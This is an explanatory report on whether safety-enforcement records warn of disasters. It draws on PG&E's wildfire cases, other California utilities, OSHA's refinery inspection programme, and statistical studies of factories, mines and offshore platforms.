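On 16 June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully causing a fire. California law caps a corporation's fine at $10,000 for each manslaughter count, and Fortune (2020) reported a total of about $4 million, including fees and the cost of the prosecution. The CPUC had fined the company more than twice as much over the Butte fire, which involved a poorly maintained pine and killed two people. The size of PG&E's fines therefore does not reflect the relative gravity of its offences.

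The CPUC's own penalty for the 2017 and 2018 fires was $2.137 billion. Courthouse News' *California Utility Chief Hits PG&E With Record $2.14B Fine for Wildfires* describes the version a commission judge issued in February 2020, which included $200 million for the state. The commission later permanently suspended that $200 million, the only part that was a fine. Of the rest, $1.823 billion was wildfire spending that PG&E could not recover from its customers, and $114 million was for safety measures and corrective actions.

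This penalty is not in the CPUC's list of electric citations because the commission imposed it in a formal investigation rather than through the citation programme. The list has no citations against any utility between June 2017 and December 2020, a period that includes the Camp Fire, the deadliest wildfire in California's history.

### Why probation and the monitor did not prevent the fire

PG&E and the CPUC disagreed about what had gone wrong, though neither said much about the monitor. In the CPUC's case over the 2017 and 2018 fires, PG&E argued that the regulator had misinterpreted several rules. It did not contest nine of the alleged violations, but it admitted no wrongdoing and said that only one of the nine, an incomplete check of a line before restoring power, was related to the start of a fire. KPBS reported that after its guilty pleas, PG&E still maintained that it valued public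 safety above all else.

CPUC staff found 12 violations connected with the Camp Fire and blamed years of inadequate inspection and maintenance. PG&E had not climbed the tower to inspect it closely, although wear on its original hanging points should have prompted a check of the plates added later. On another tower, inspectors had also missed a C-hook that had lost more than half of its metal. PG&E made detailed climbing inspections from 19 September to 5 November 2018, three days before the fire, but used an outdated form.

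When CPUC president Michael Picker announced the case on falsified gas records, he called the findings another example of why the commission was investigating PG&E's safety culture. The Butte County prosecutors went further and wrote of "a corporate culture of elevating profits over safety".

The CPUC's account explains the fire better, because a second badly worn hook is hard to attribute to chance. It is weaker evidence about company culture, because investigators were looking for faults after 85 deaths and did not compare PG&E's old towers with another utility's. In either case, a monitor was unlikely to find the hook, since he had less than two years to discover wear that had built up over decades. PG&E's inspection records would not have shown him a defect that the inspectors had missed.

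The monitor's duties may also have focused him on the gas pipelines. In a statement written after the 2020 pleas, PG&E said he was to ensure that the company took reasonable steps to keep both its gas pipelines and its electric operations safe. The statement mentions specific technical assessments for the pipelines but none for the power lines. That emphasis made sense after the San Bruno pipeline explosion, but it meant that the criminal sentence was aimed mainly at preventing a repeat of the crime that had led to it.

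More fires followed during the probation, when the danger was already known. PG&E's equipment started the Kincade fire in October 2019. The Zogg fire killed four people in September 2020 after a pine fell on a PG&E line. Claims Journal's *PG&E Charged in California Wildfire Last Year That Killed Four* (2021) reports that two counties alleged the tree had been marked for removal two years earlier, and that PG&E replied it had later decided the tree could stay. The criminal case over the Zogg fire ended in 2023 without a conviction. The Dixie fire burned more than 960,000 acres in 2021.

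The monitor did not stop PG&E's lines from starting these large fires, but nobody knows how many there would have been without him. Probation is a sign that a court expects further trouble, but it gives little assurance that the trouble will be prevented.

### Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric

California's other two large electric utilities have the same regulator as PG&E and face similar wind and drought, so comparing PG&E with them is fairer than comparing BP or Boeing with their rivals. CPUC's *Resolution SED-13* (2026) summarises several past penalties against those two utilities.

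Southern California Edison agreed to pay $37 million over the Malibu Canyon fire, which started when three utility poles fell in a windstorm in 2007. It admitted that one pole was overloaded and that it had withheld relevant information from the regulator. In 2017 Edison agreed to a $4 million fine and $11 million of repairs over power failures in Long Beach that had caused underground fires and explosions. San Diego Gas & Electric paid $14.35 million over 2007 fires that killed two people and destroyed more than 1,100 homes.

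On electricity alone, Edison had a worse record than PG&E before the Camp Fire. Edison's penalties in these cases came to $52 million, compared with $9.2 million for PG&E's five citations. Both totals are incomplete, because the resolution gives only examples and the citation list has gaps. For example, the list omits an $8 million citation that KERO's *California Public Utilities Commission issues multiple multi-million dollar citations* says Edison received over a fallen line in 2015. Still, an outsider who ignored PG&E's gas record could reasonably have judged Edison the more dangerous operator of power lines.

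Including gas enforcement reverses the companies' order. Neither of the other companies appears to have had convictions like PG&E's, and none of their penalties approached $1.6 billion. In this case, the gas record was a warning about the company that later caused the Camp Fire, but it concerned a different hazard.

Edison also had a destructive fire in 2017, the Thomas fire, which started in Ventura County that December. Like PG&E's fires of that autumn, it was not yet in the enforcement record when Paradise burned. County investigators reported in 2019 that Edison's power lines had touched in high wind, and in 2021 the CPUC approved a $550 million settlement covering the Thomas fire and four others from 2017 and 2018.

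Edison's worst fire, the Eaton fire, broke out near Altadena, outside Los Angeles, during a windstorm on 7 January 2025. It killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,000 buildings. On 4 August 2026 the Los Angeles County Fire Department and Cal Fire announced that electrical arcing on an Edison transmission tower had caused it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Edison tower caused deadly Eaton fire that devastated Altadena, long-awaited investigation finds* (2026). The transmission line was out of service and about a century old.

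The investigators relied partly on video. KESQ's *LA Fire Department report says SoCal Edison electrical tower sparked deadly Eaton* (2026) describes two arcs in quick succession and burning material falling from the tower into dry vegetation, which caught fire about 12 seconds later. Edison said it was reviewing the report and repeated that its equipment was "likely" associated with the ignition. KSL's *Southern California Edison tower sparked devastating LA County's Eaton fire, report finds* notes that Edison has also sued Los Angeles County and others, claiming they share responsibility for the scale of the disaster. A criminal investigation into Edison's conduct was still under way when the Los Angeles Times published *Utilities lobby for shield from wildfire costs* (2026).

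Before January 2025, PG&E looked like a worse risk than Edison by almost any measure. It had the convictions, the larger penalties and the deadlier fires, yet the next fire to kill more than a dozen people was Edison's. A looser rule that flagged any utility with a past penalty for a fire would have caught Edison, but it would also have flagged the other two large Californian utilities, PG&E and San Diego Gas & Electric.

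After the Kincade fire, which started on a transmission line, the California Public Utilities Commission penalised PG&E $125 million in a settlement that made its shareholders bear $85 million of the cost of removing abandoned transmission equipment. The penalty related closely to the Eaton fire. It put the danger of leaving old lines standing on the public record before 2025, though in a case against PG&E rather than Edison.

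San Diego Gas & Electric may provide a third comparison. In October 2026 the Norte fire burned 570 acres and damaged or destroyed six homes in and around San Clemente. KPBS's *SDG&E sued over Norte Fire in San Clemente* (2026) reports that a power failure occurred nearby two minutes before the first reports of fire. A resident has sued the company, which says investigators have not established whether the power failure and the fire were connected.

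The comparison should also account for exposure. PG&E's territory covers 70,000 square miles, far more than San Diego Gas & Electric's, so it would probably have more fires even if it maintained its lines equally well. Fires and citations per mile of line in areas with high fire risk would be a better guide than totals.

### The years between a fire and its citation

Regulators can take years to issue a citation for a fire, and recent cases have taken longer than the 19 months between the Butte fire and the resulting fines.

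| Fire | Company | Fire or first report to the CPUC | Penalty | Amount | Full months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brewer | PG&E | July 2021 | Citation, May 2023 | $132,500 | 21 |
| Old | PG&E | June 2022 | Citation, April 2024 | $800,500 | 22 |
| Fairview | Southern California Edison | September 2022 | Citation, March 2025 | $2.2 million | 30 |
| Edgewood | PG&E | June 2022 | Citation, May 2025 | $7.149 million | 34 |
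| Mosquito | PG&E | September 2022 | Proposed settlement, July 2026 | $22 million | 46 |

The Edgewood fire burned 20 acres in Woodside, south of San Francisco, on 21 June 2022 and injured four firefighters. In CPUC's *Citation Issued Pursuant to Decision 16-09-055* (2025), staff conclude that the most likely cause was contact or arcing between two power lines, one running too close above the other. They began investigating the day after the fire and finished their report in December 2023. They sent PG&E a notice of violation in January 2024, and the company replied in February. They issued the citation 15 months after that reply, so almost half the time between the fire and the citation passed after staff had both the evidence and the company's answer.

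PG&E had data showing the defect long before the fire. A laser scan in September 2016 measured a gap of 69.6 inches between the lines, where the rules required 96. Nineteen patrols and inspections then missed the problem. In June 2020 an engineering review measured the gap at 27.6 inches, and PG&E should have fixed it within a year. Workers were replacing the pole on the day the fire started. The public citation came more than eight and a half years after the scan.

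Enforcement over the Mosquito fire, which destroyed about 78 buildings, has taken even longer. CPUC staff did not send PG&E a notice of violation until July 2025, nearly three years after the fire, and they published a proposed settlement a year later for the commissioners to consider in August 2026. PG&E admits some violations, disputes others and denies that it was at fault for the fire.

The table probably understates the usual delay because it includes only fires that have already led to a citation or proposed penalty. Fires still under investigation will have longer delays, if they lead to penalties at all. The delay also makes the record less useful as a warning. With a lag of two to four years, a company's latest citations reflect how it maintained its lines several years ago, so it may look dangerous after it has improved or safe after it has deteriorated.

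Other breaches appear in the enforcement record sooner. In December 2025, 11 months after the Eaton fire, the CPUC fined Edison $7,865,360 for its conduct during the January 2025 windstorms. But the CPUC's *Citation Issued Pursuant to Resolution WSEB-1* (2025) does not concern the fire. It concerns the company's deliberate power cuts, particularly its failure to send customers 184,960 advance notices.

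## How to test whether enforcement records predict disasters

Texas City, Deepwater Horizon, the 737 MAX and the Camp Fire cannot show how well enforcement records predict disasters, because that depends on how common bad records are among all firms. Suppose 90 percent of large firms in hazardous industries have records about as bad as these. Four firms picked at random would then all have bad records about two times in three. Such records would be nearly worthless as warnings. If only 5 percent of firms had them, four firms picked at random would almost never all have bad records. Researchers cannot learn which figure is closer to the truth by studying only BP, Boeing and PG&E.

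The four cases also can't show the hit rate, which is the share of disasters preceded by warnings in the enforcement record. Anyone writing about warning signs has a reason to choose disasters at firms with bad records and pass over those at firms with clean ones. The comparison between PG&E and California's other two large electric utilities was fairer, but three companies are too few for a test.

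### Setting up a fair test

American oil refineries are a better group to test because they have similar hazards, there are well over a hundred of them, and OSHA inspected many of them under a single programme after the Texas City explosion.

An analyst would start by listing every refinery operating on a chosen date. The Center for Public Integrity (2011), an investigative newsroom, counted 148. The list has to include refineries that closed later, because a disaster may have caused the closure. A list made for another purpose can easily leave them out. For example, NRDC's *Fires, explosions, and other serious incidents* (2026), an exhibit in a lawsuit by an environmental group, covers accidents since 1987 at refineries that use hydrofluoric acid and are still operating. It omits closed refineries and those that never had an accident.

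The next step is to choose the unit, which can be a site, a division or a whole company. If each refinery has a 2 percent chance of a disaster in ten years, and the risks are independent, a company with ten refineries has about an 18 percent chance of at least one. A flag on companies will therefore seem more accurate than a flag on sites, but an inspector can't use it to decide which refinery to visit, and so needs a test of sites. A test of single sites, however, could not detect the kind of link that people saw between BP's accidents in Texas and Alaska and the blowout at its well in the Gulf. An insurer covering the whole company might prefer a test of companies.

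The analyst then writes down the rule for the flag and the date it applies. Small details of the rule can change the result. In October 2008 state inspectors cited Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington, for 17 serious process safety violations, and the state later withdrew 14 of them in a settlement. In April 2010 an explosion there killed seven workers. A rule of "ten or more serious citations" would have flagged the refinery if it counted citations as issued, but not if it counted only those left after the settlement.

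Nothing issued after the chosen date can count towards the flag. A boiler explosion at the Wynnewood refinery killed two workers in September 2012. OSHA then alleged 12 process safety violations, five of them repeated, according to the tribunal that hears contested OSHA cases (OSHRC, 2019). Those citations came too late to be a warning, but the earlier citations that led OSHA to classify five violations as repeated might have been one.

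The base rate depends largely on how a disaster is defined. Refinery fires are common. The Center for Public Integrity found at least 80 at 59 refineries from the start of 2009 to early 2011, so about 40 percent of refineries had one in roughly two years. Serious accidents are rarer. Jordan Barab, then OSHA's deputy head, testified in June 2010 that the agency had counted more than 20 serious accidents at refineries in five years, according to the U.S. Senate's *Production Over Protections* (2012). If each happened at a different site, about 14 percent of refineries had one in that period. Explosions as deadly as the one at Texas City are much rarer.

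The test also needs a fixed follow-up period. SafetyNow's *Oil Company Cited for Workplace Safety and Health Violations* reports that OSHA cited a refinery in Trainer, Pennsylvania, for 27 violations after an inspection in June 2008. NRDC lists a fire there in June 2026 that injured at least three people. Without a fixed period, an analyst could count the 2008 citations as a successful warning of a fire 18 years later, and almost any flag would eventually count as a success.

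The analyst then counts the hits, false alarms, misses and correct all-clears. Finally, the analyst tries the same rule on a later period or a different group of sites. Someone who tests 20 rules on the same refineries will probably find one that fits by luck, and that rule may fail on new data.

### From four counts to a probability

An outsider who sees a flag wants to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged sites that go on to have a disaster. It depends on three quantities:

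positive predictive value = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

In the formula, h is the hit rate, f is the false alarm rate (the share of sites without a disaster that the rule flags anyway), and p is the base rate. Out of N sites, pN have a disaster, and the rule flags hpN of them. The other (1 − p)N have no disaster, and the rule flags f(1 − p)N of those. Dividing hpN by the total number of flagged sites, hpN + f(1 − p)N, cancels N and gives the formula.

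In an invented example, three of 150 refineries have a disaster within ten years, so the base rate is 2 percent. An analyst tries a loose flag, such as any serious citation in the previous five years, and a strict one, such as a willful citation in the same period.

| | Loose flag | Strict flag |
|---|---|---|
| Refineries flagged | 90 | 15 |
| Hits | 3 | 2 |
| False alarms | 87 | 13 |
| Misses | 0 | 1 |
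| Correct all-clears | 60 | 134 |
| Hit rate (h) | 100% | 66.7% |
| False alarm rate (f) | 59.2% | 8.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 3.3% | 13.3% |

The loose flag marks every refinery that has a disaster, but only 3.3 percent of the refineries it marks have one, not much above the base rate of 2 percent. Of the 15 refineries with the strict flag, two (13.3 percent) have a disaster. That is nearly seven times the base rate, but most of these refineries still never have one. Of the 135 refineries without the strict flag, one (0.7 percent) has a disaster.

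Most of the false alarms occur because disasters are rare. Only three of the 150 refineries have a disaster, so even a small false alarm rate produces more false alarms than hits. To be right half the time, a flag that caught all three could wrongly include only three of the other 147.

The same strict flag would be right far more often if it predicted a more common event. If its hit rate and false alarm rate stayed the same, its warnings would be right about 55 percent of the time for an event that affects 14 percent of refineries, and 83 percent of the time for one that affects 40 percent. In practice, both rates would probably change with the event. Still, a rule that predicts small fires well may be poor at predicting explosions that kill many people.

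Three disasters are also too few for a convincing test. A random draw of 90 of the 150 refineries would include all three that had disasters about 21 percent of the time, so the loose flag's perfect hit rate is weak evidence. A random draw of 15 would include at least two of the three only 2.7 percent of the time, so the strict flag's two hits are stronger evidence. But if one of those two disasters had happened at an unflagged refinery instead, the strict flag would have had only one hit, and a random draw would do at least that well 27 percent of the time. Getting many more disasters means studying more sites, more years or a less extreme event, and each of those makes the cases less alike.

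### OSHA's refinery programme

OSHA launched its refinery programme in June 2007, after the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) recommended one in its report on Texas City. According to the CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2015), federal inspectors had visited 61 refineries by the end of 2013 and issued 1,288 citations (about 21 per refinery), 963 of them for process safety (about 16 per refinery). State agencies inspected another 13 refineries and proposed 262 citations (about 20 per refinery). OSHA inspected Texas City separately.

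These totals don't include the number of refineries with no citations, which a test needs most. OSHA's *Refinery NEP First Year Inspection Results* (2009) gives the closest figure. OSHA completed 14 inspections in the first year, and all 14 refineries received citations, with an average of 25 for process safety. If a fifth of all refineries would have passed without a citation, a random sample of 14 would include none of them only about 4 percent of the time. The true share was therefore probably below a fifth if the first 14 were typical, but OSHA may have started with the refineries that worried it most.

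Another set of figures cannot be used to count clean refineries, though it seems to suggest that clean results were common. Oil & Gas Journal's *ASSE* quotes an OSHA specialist who counted 165 inspections and 681 violations partway through the programme. That is about four violations per inspection, but he gave the average as 11.5. He probably averaged only the inspections that led to citations, which would mean that only about 59 of the 165 did. However, the 165 included inspections of contractors as well as refiners, and some may still have been open.

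If nearly every inspected refinery has a process safety citation, flagging the refineries that have one produces a hit rate and a false alarm rate that are both close to 100 percent. The formula then gives a positive predictive value close to the base rate.

A flag for willful citations would have been much more selective. An earlier analysis by the Center for Public Integrity found that two BP refineries, at Texas City and near Toledo, Ohio, accounted for 829 of the 851 willful citations that OSHA issued to refiners between June 2007 and February 2010. The totals exaggerate the gap because OSHA counted many instances separately. At the Toledo refinery, 39 of the 42 alleged willful violations were counted this way, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *US Labor Department's OSHA proposes more than $3 million in fines*. Even allowing for that, a rule of "more than 20 willful citations"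 would have flagged only the two BP sites on 1 April 2010, the day before the explosion at Anacortes. A flag for any serious process safety citation would have covered Anacortes, along with nearly every other refinery that inspectors had examined closely.

The Center for Public Integrity also found that, by November 2010, 24 of the 58 refineries federal officials had inspected, or 41 percent, had had a fire or explosion since their inspection began. About 40 percent of all American refineries had a fire in the roughly two years from the start of 2009. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but it gives no sign that the inspected refineries were unusually dangerous. It also cannot show whether the refineries with the most citations had the most fires.

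### Four sources of bias

A test can follow all these steps and still give the wrong answer, because citations depend on more than how dangerous a site is.

Inspectors examine some firms more thoroughly than others. According to Barab (2012), in *OSHA's Refinery & Chemical National Emphasis Programs*, 73 percent of OSHA's process safety inspections before 2007 began with an accident, complaint or referral. Almost all inspections under the refinery programme were planned, and each took about 1,000 hours, compared with 25 for an average OSHA inspection. Marshall (2012), in *OSHA's Refinery & Chemical National Emphasis Programs*, reports an average of 11.2 citations per inspection under the programme, compared with 2.3 in earlier process safety inspections. Citations rose because inspectors had more time, better training and a list of specific questions, not because refineries had become five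 times as dangerous.

This bias can make a flag look better or worse than it is. If inspectors issue citations because an accident brought them in, the citations may predict the next accident only because the earlier accident does. If inspectors rarely visit a dangerous site, its record will be short and the flag will miss it. The best correction is to compare sites that had the same kind of planned inspection. Dividing citations by inspection hours also helps, but imperfectly, because inspectors may find the most obvious breaches first. OSHA could also choose some sites to inspect at random, including sites with clean records.

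Some refineries have no comparable inspection. The Center for Public Integrity reported that 23 were exempt from the programme because they belonged to a voluntary scheme for employers that agree to stricter safety rules. OSHA could still inspect them after an accident or complaint. An analyst should treat their inspection results as missing or compare these refineries only with one another.

The refinery programme's figures are also hard to compare with more recent ones. In 2017 OSHA merged the programme into one for chemical plants, which Marshall describes as less comprehensive, with a few questions about selected units. CSB slides list eight federal process safety inspections of refineries in 2017, eight in 2018 and 15 in the first eight months of 2019. Planned inspections are still a minority in the wider industry. SafetyRecord's *Petroleum and Coal Products Manufacturing OSHA Inspections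 and Citations* (2026) puts them at 24.8 percent of all inspections, and those prompted by complaints at 29 percent.

Repairs cause the opposite problem, because if a citation leads a firm to fix a hazard, it may prevent the disaster it would otherwise have predicted. Suppose repairs had prevented one of the two disasters at the invented refineries with the strict flag. The flag would then have been right once in 15 times, or 6.7 percent, which is half the original rate, because enforcement had worked.

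To correct for this, an analyst needs the date of each repair to compare the periods before and after it. Repairs can come long after the citation. The Center for Public Integrity found that refinery owners contested 53 percent of violations between 2000 and mid-2010, and that a contested case took about 20 months on average to close. Outside Oregon, employers did not have to correct a hazard while they contested the citation. An analyst can therefore roughly compare contested citations with repaired ones, although firms that contest may differ in other ways. Repairs may also be partial. Barab told the Senate hearing that BP fixed the violations OSHA had identified at its Toledo refinery, but inspectors later found the same violations in other units.

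Large firms collect more citations because they have more for inspectors to examine. Under the refinery programme, Sunoco received 127 citations, ConocoPhillips 119 and Citgo 101. Ranking these companies by danger would also require the number of refineries and process units each one had. For example, a site with 15 citations across 30 units has half a citation per unit, while a site with ten citations across five units has two per unit.

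Size also makes a disaster more likely, since each extra unit is another place where one can start. A count of citations might therefore predict disasters simply because it measures size. To remove the effect of size, an analyst can compare refineries of similar capacity, or count both citations and disasters per unit. This helps in judging how well a company manages its refineries, but a regulator deciding where the next explosion is most likely would lose useful information.

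Finally, inspectors may cite a different breach from the one that later causes a disaster. Only 27 of the citations under the refinery programme concerned blowdown systems, although the CSB had asked for a programme because such systems were dangerous. Many others concerned documents. Marshall's examples include inaccurate equipment diagrams and an accident report that omitted the investigation's start date. Marshall also lists pipes thinner than their retirement limit, broken gas detectors, and 23 recommendations from a 1996 hazard study that the refinery had never resolved. All of these may appear in the record as process safety citations.

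The record of Delek's refinery in Tyler, Texas, shows how hard it is to match a citation to an accident. OSHA began a programme inspection there in February 2008 and cited the refinery for 16 violations. Claims Journal (2011) reports that a judge later upheld seven serious citations from the inspection, which had found process safety violations, an unguarded shaft and unlabelled chemical vessels. In November 2008 a pipe ruptured, causing an explosion that killed two workers. OSHA then alleged that Delek had used the pipe for more than five years past its retirement date. It is unclear whether any of the citations from the inspection concerned that pipe, but a simple test would still count Tyler as a correct prediction.

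The analyst should sort citations by hazard before learning which sites had disasters, or have someone who doesn't know do it. The analyst can then count hits twice, first including any disaster at a flagged site and then only those where the cited hazard matched the cause. If citations predict disasters only on the broader count, they may still reflect poor management in general. A long-unresolved safety recommendation could also be a sign of poor management, even if it concerned a different unit from the one where the disaster happened. Matching is limited because inspectors see only part of a refinery. Bill Hoyle, who led the CSB's Texas City investigation and later advised the refinery workers' union, said OSHA's programme covered only one or two process units at each site.

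### When a weak flag justifies an inspection

A flag that is wrong 87 percent of the time can still be worth using. Suppose a regulator can inspect 15 of the 150 invented refineries, three of which will have a disaster. If it chooses at random, it will inspect an average of 0.3 of those three. Choosing at random from the 90 with the loose flag raises the average to 0.5, while inspecting the 15 with the strict flag reaches two. The regulator should probably still keep a few inspections for refineries without the strict flag, because the third disaster happens at one of them.

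Such priorities matter because thorough inspections take a lot of time. Inspecting 61 refineries at 1,000 hours each takes as much time as about 2,400 average OSHA inspections. The Center for Public Integrity reported that only seven of the 320 inspectors OSHA had trained in process safety worked on it full time.

Acting on a flag is worthwhile when the positive predictive value is greater than C / (eL), where C is the cost of the action, L is the loss from a disaster, and e is the chance that the action prevents a disaster that would otherwise happen.

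Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an inspection costs the regulator and the refinery $500,000 in total, a disaster costs $500 million, and an inspection prevents one disaster in four. The threshold is then 0.4 percent, which is below even the base rate of 2 percent. The regulator should therefore inspect every refinery if it has the staff, as OSHA set out to do in 2007. The flag is mainly useful for deciding which refineries to inspect first. Many of the false alarms would still lead to useful repairs, since a refinery can have hazards without having a disaster in the next ten years.

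If closing a refinery costs $100 million and is certain to prevent the disaster, the threshold rises to 20 percent. Even the strict flag, at 13.3 percent, would not justify closure without other evidence, such as an inspection that found the hazard still there.

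## What studies of many firms found

Disasters are too rare for most statistical methods, so researchers who compare many firms usually count everyday injuries instead. In mining, accidental deaths are common enough to study as well. This research can show whether firms with bad records later have more accidents, but it gives only indirect evidence about explosions and blowouts.

Most of the researchers also wanted to know whether enforcement makes workplaces safer, which is a different question from whether an enforcement record predicts accidents. If citations lead to repairs, a study may find no link between citations and later injuries, even though the cited sites were more dangerous before the citations.

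### Repeated violations at factories

Recent evidence from American factories suggests that repeated violations are a stronger warning sign than isolated ones. Across 9,004 manufacturing sites from 2016 to 2020 (32,943 yearly observations), isolated violations had no significant association with the accident rate the following year, but sites where OSHA found violations in several years had higher accident rates.

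Accident rates were also about 2 percent lower in the year after an inspection, whether or not the inspector found a violation. The drop followed planned inspections and those prompted by referrals, but not those prompted by complaints. An inspection thus seems to focus managers' attention on safety even if it adds nothing to the site's record.

The result for repeated violations most directly supports using enforcement records as warnings, but it concerns ordinary accidents. It may also partly reflect how OSHA chooses where to inspect, since inspectors often return to a site because of an accident or complaint.

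Fan, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Safety regulation enforcement and production safety*, examined 2,965 manufacturers listed on American stock exchanges and 4,474 OSHA violation records. Firms with past violations were less likely to break the same clause again, but they broke other clauses more often and had more violations in total. The firms seem to have fixed what the inspector had cited but not the wider problem, which may be why violations recur.

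If this is right, OSHA's "repeated" category misses much of the pattern, because it covers only violations that involve the same or a substantially similar hazard. An outsider would do better to count all of a firm's violations over several years. However, Fan and colleagues measured later violations, not accidents, and part of the correlation could exist because inspectors visit some firms more often than others.

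The link between past and later violations was weaker at firms that had paid larger fines and at firms certified under OHSAS 18001, a voluntary standard for managing workplace safety. A large fine may therefore be an ambiguous sign, since it suggests a serious breach but may also have led the firm to make broader changes.

### Citations and injuries in mines

Mines allow a fairer comparison than factories because inspectors visit every mine. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) must inspect every surface mine at least twice a year and every underground mine at least four times. A mine with few citations has therefore been inspected regularly, which is often untrue of a factory with few citations.

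Yorio, Willmer and Haight (2014), in *Interpreting MSHA Citations Through the Lens of Occupational Health and Safety Management*, compared each mine's citations in one year with its reported injuries and illnesses in the next. They studied 13,241 mines from 2003 to 2005 and about 13,700 from 2006 to 2010, which together received more than 900,000 citations. They controlled for the number of employees, average working hours and the previous year's injuries. The table shows the change in the next year's injuries for each additional citation or order, by type.

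| Kind of citation or order | 2003–2005 | 2006–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Any citation | −1.5% | −0.2% |
| Hazard reasonably likely to cause a serious injury | −0.8% | −0.3% |
| Order to withdraw workers or equipment | −0.8% | −0.2% |
| High negligence or reckless disregard | −1.0% | −0.3% |
| Missing or incomplete safety plan | −4.5% | −4.8% |
| Failure to check for hazards | −4.4% | −5.8% |
| Failure to investigate an accident or follow up hearing loss | −18.5% | −10.1% |

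Larger fines also made almost no difference. On these figures, flagging mines with many citations, grave citations or large fines would not have identified those about to have more injuries.

That reading may be too pessimistic, because the model allowed each mine and each owner to have its own underlying injury level. If a mine had many citations and many injuries every year, the model could treat the injuries as normal for that mine. This may have hidden the lasting differences between mines that an outsider would most like to detect. The results are better evidence of what happened after a mine received more citations than of which mines were dangerous.

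Yorio and colleagues suggest that managers learn from some citations how to prevent accidents. A mine cited for failing to check a drilling area, for example, has to start a routine that could reveal many hazards, whereas a mine cited for an unguarded machine may only add a guard. The 18.5 percent figure calls for caution, though, because only two rules fell into that group and a mine received such a citation about once in 50 years on average. A mine that fails to investigate accidents may also fail to report them, which would make its later injury count too low.

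These findings don't test whether citations predict disasters. The 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 miners, which would be less than 0.1 percent of the 39,014 injuries and illnesses in the second period, so the overall results would have looked much the same even if citations had predicted such explosions perfectly.

### From minor accidents to fatal ones

Many safety managers assume that minor accidents are a warning sign of fatal ones. The idea comes from Herbert Heinrich, who analysed about 50,000 incidents in the 1930s and proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 near misses, a ratio he drew as a triangle. Critics argue that severe accidents often have different causes from minor ones, and nobody can check the ratio because Heinrich's original data are lost or unavailable.

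Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, tested a version of the idea on 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. They counted 668 cases of a mine having at least one death in a year, and compared each with that mine's incidents the year before. An odds ratio of 2 in the table means the odds of a fatal year were twice as high.

| Previous year's record | Odds ratio on its own | After allowing for hours worked |
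|---|---|---|
| Each permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Each injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Each lesser reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Each near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 |
| 1–16 lost or restricted days in total, compared with none | 2.55 | 0.95 (not significant) |
| 17–100 days, compared with none | 6.30 | 1.75 |
| More than 100 days, compared with none | 17.34 | 2.69 |

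In the first four rows, the second column also allows for the other three kinds of incident.

Much of the apparent warning was due to mine size. Large mines have more injuries and deaths because their employees work more hours in total. Adjusting for hours worked shrinks the odds ratios, but mines with more than 100 lost or restricted days still had nearly three times the odds of a fatal year.

Even the larger ratios also correspond to a small absolute risk, because fatal years were rare. Yorio and Moore's figures for how long the mines were active imply roughly 200,000 mine-years of operation, of which about 0.3 percent were fatal. Mines with no lost days must have had a rate at or below that average. Even at 17 times their odds, a mine with more than 100 lost days had at most about a 6 percent chance of a fatal year. Flagging all such mines would have produced at least 15 false alarms for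 every correct warning.

Near misses deserve more attention than their small odds ratio suggests. Mines must report roof falls, gas or dust explosions, floods, hoist failures and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes, even if nobody is hurt. These events are the mining equivalent of process safety incidents. Mines that had a death in a given year had reported 1.21 near misses per 200,000 hours worked the year before, almost seven times the rate of 0.18 at other mines. Their rate of injuries with lost or restricted days was only about twice as high as at other mines.

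The type of mine may explain part of the gap. Almost half the mines in the study were sand and gravel mines, where a roof fall is unlikely, and the model did not separate them from coal mines. A high rate of near misses could therefore indicate that a mine is underground rather than badly run. A better test would compare coal mines with one another.

The findings also may not hold in other years. A permanently disabling injury was the strongest single predictor from 2000 to 2012, but it had no significant effect when Yorio and colleagues studied mines from 2006 to 2017, even though the two periods overlap. There were only 1,613 such injuries in the first 13-year period, so estimates of their effect may be unstable.

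Neither study offers much evidence about disasters. Of the 413 fatal mine-years between 2006 and 2017, only 21 involved more than one death. Those 21 include Crandall Canyon in 2007, where nine workers died, and the Upper Big Branch explosion, but some of the others may combine separate accidents at the same mine. Yorio and colleagues also counted every fatal year equally, so their results cannot show whether the warning signs of an accident that kills one miner differ from those of an explosion that kills 29.

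### Accidents and inspections offshore

Pulsipher, Iledare and colleagues (1998) studied offshore companies for their regulator, the Minerals Management Service, in *Environmental and Safety Risks of an Expanding Role for Independents*. They reasoned that companies with more violations per inspection should have fewer accidents afterwards if they correct the faults that inspectors find, but more if violations mainly reveal careless managers.

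They tested this on 143 companies that operated in the Gulf of Mexico from 1987 to 1993. They gave each accident one point if it involved no injuries, five if it involved injuries and 25 if it involved a death, then divided each company's total by its number of platforms. A 1 percent rise in violations per inspection was associated with an accident score 0.21 percent lower in the same year and 0.09 percent lower in the next. They concluded that the evidence favoured the first answer.

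The oil spill results went in the same direction but are hard to believe. Taken literally, they imply that a company with 10 percent more violations per inspection two years in a row would spill about half as much oil. The volume spilled may be too uneven from year to year for a reliable estimate, since many spills are very small.

Even the accident result does not rule out the second answer. Careless companies may have started with more violations and more accidents, and repairs after inspections may then have reduced their accidents by more than that initial difference. The scoring also gave every fatal accident 25 points, so a 1989 Gulf platform accident that killed seven people would have counted the same as one that killed a single worker.

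The age of an operator's platforms was a clearer warning sign than its violations. A 1 percent increase in the average age of a company's platforms was associated with a 0.36 percent higher accident score. Pulsipher and colleagues also tested whether a few "bad actors" caused the industry's poor results. Relatively few companies had records significantly different from what the model predicted, and some of them ran many platforms. Removing the bad actors did not change the overall pattern, so the problem was not confined to a few companies that a regulator could single out.

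In *Preliminary Empirical Assessment of Offshore Production Platforms in the Gulf of Mexico*, written for the research institute Resources for the Future, Muehlenbachs, Cohen and Gerarden (2011) studied 3,020 platforms between 1996 and 2010. They used inspection results and the incidents that companies reported, such as blowouts, fires, injuries and pollution. Violations tended to recur at the same platforms, and the study found little evidence that enforcement deterred them. Like the factory studies, this suggests that a record of violations reflects something lasting about how a company operates.

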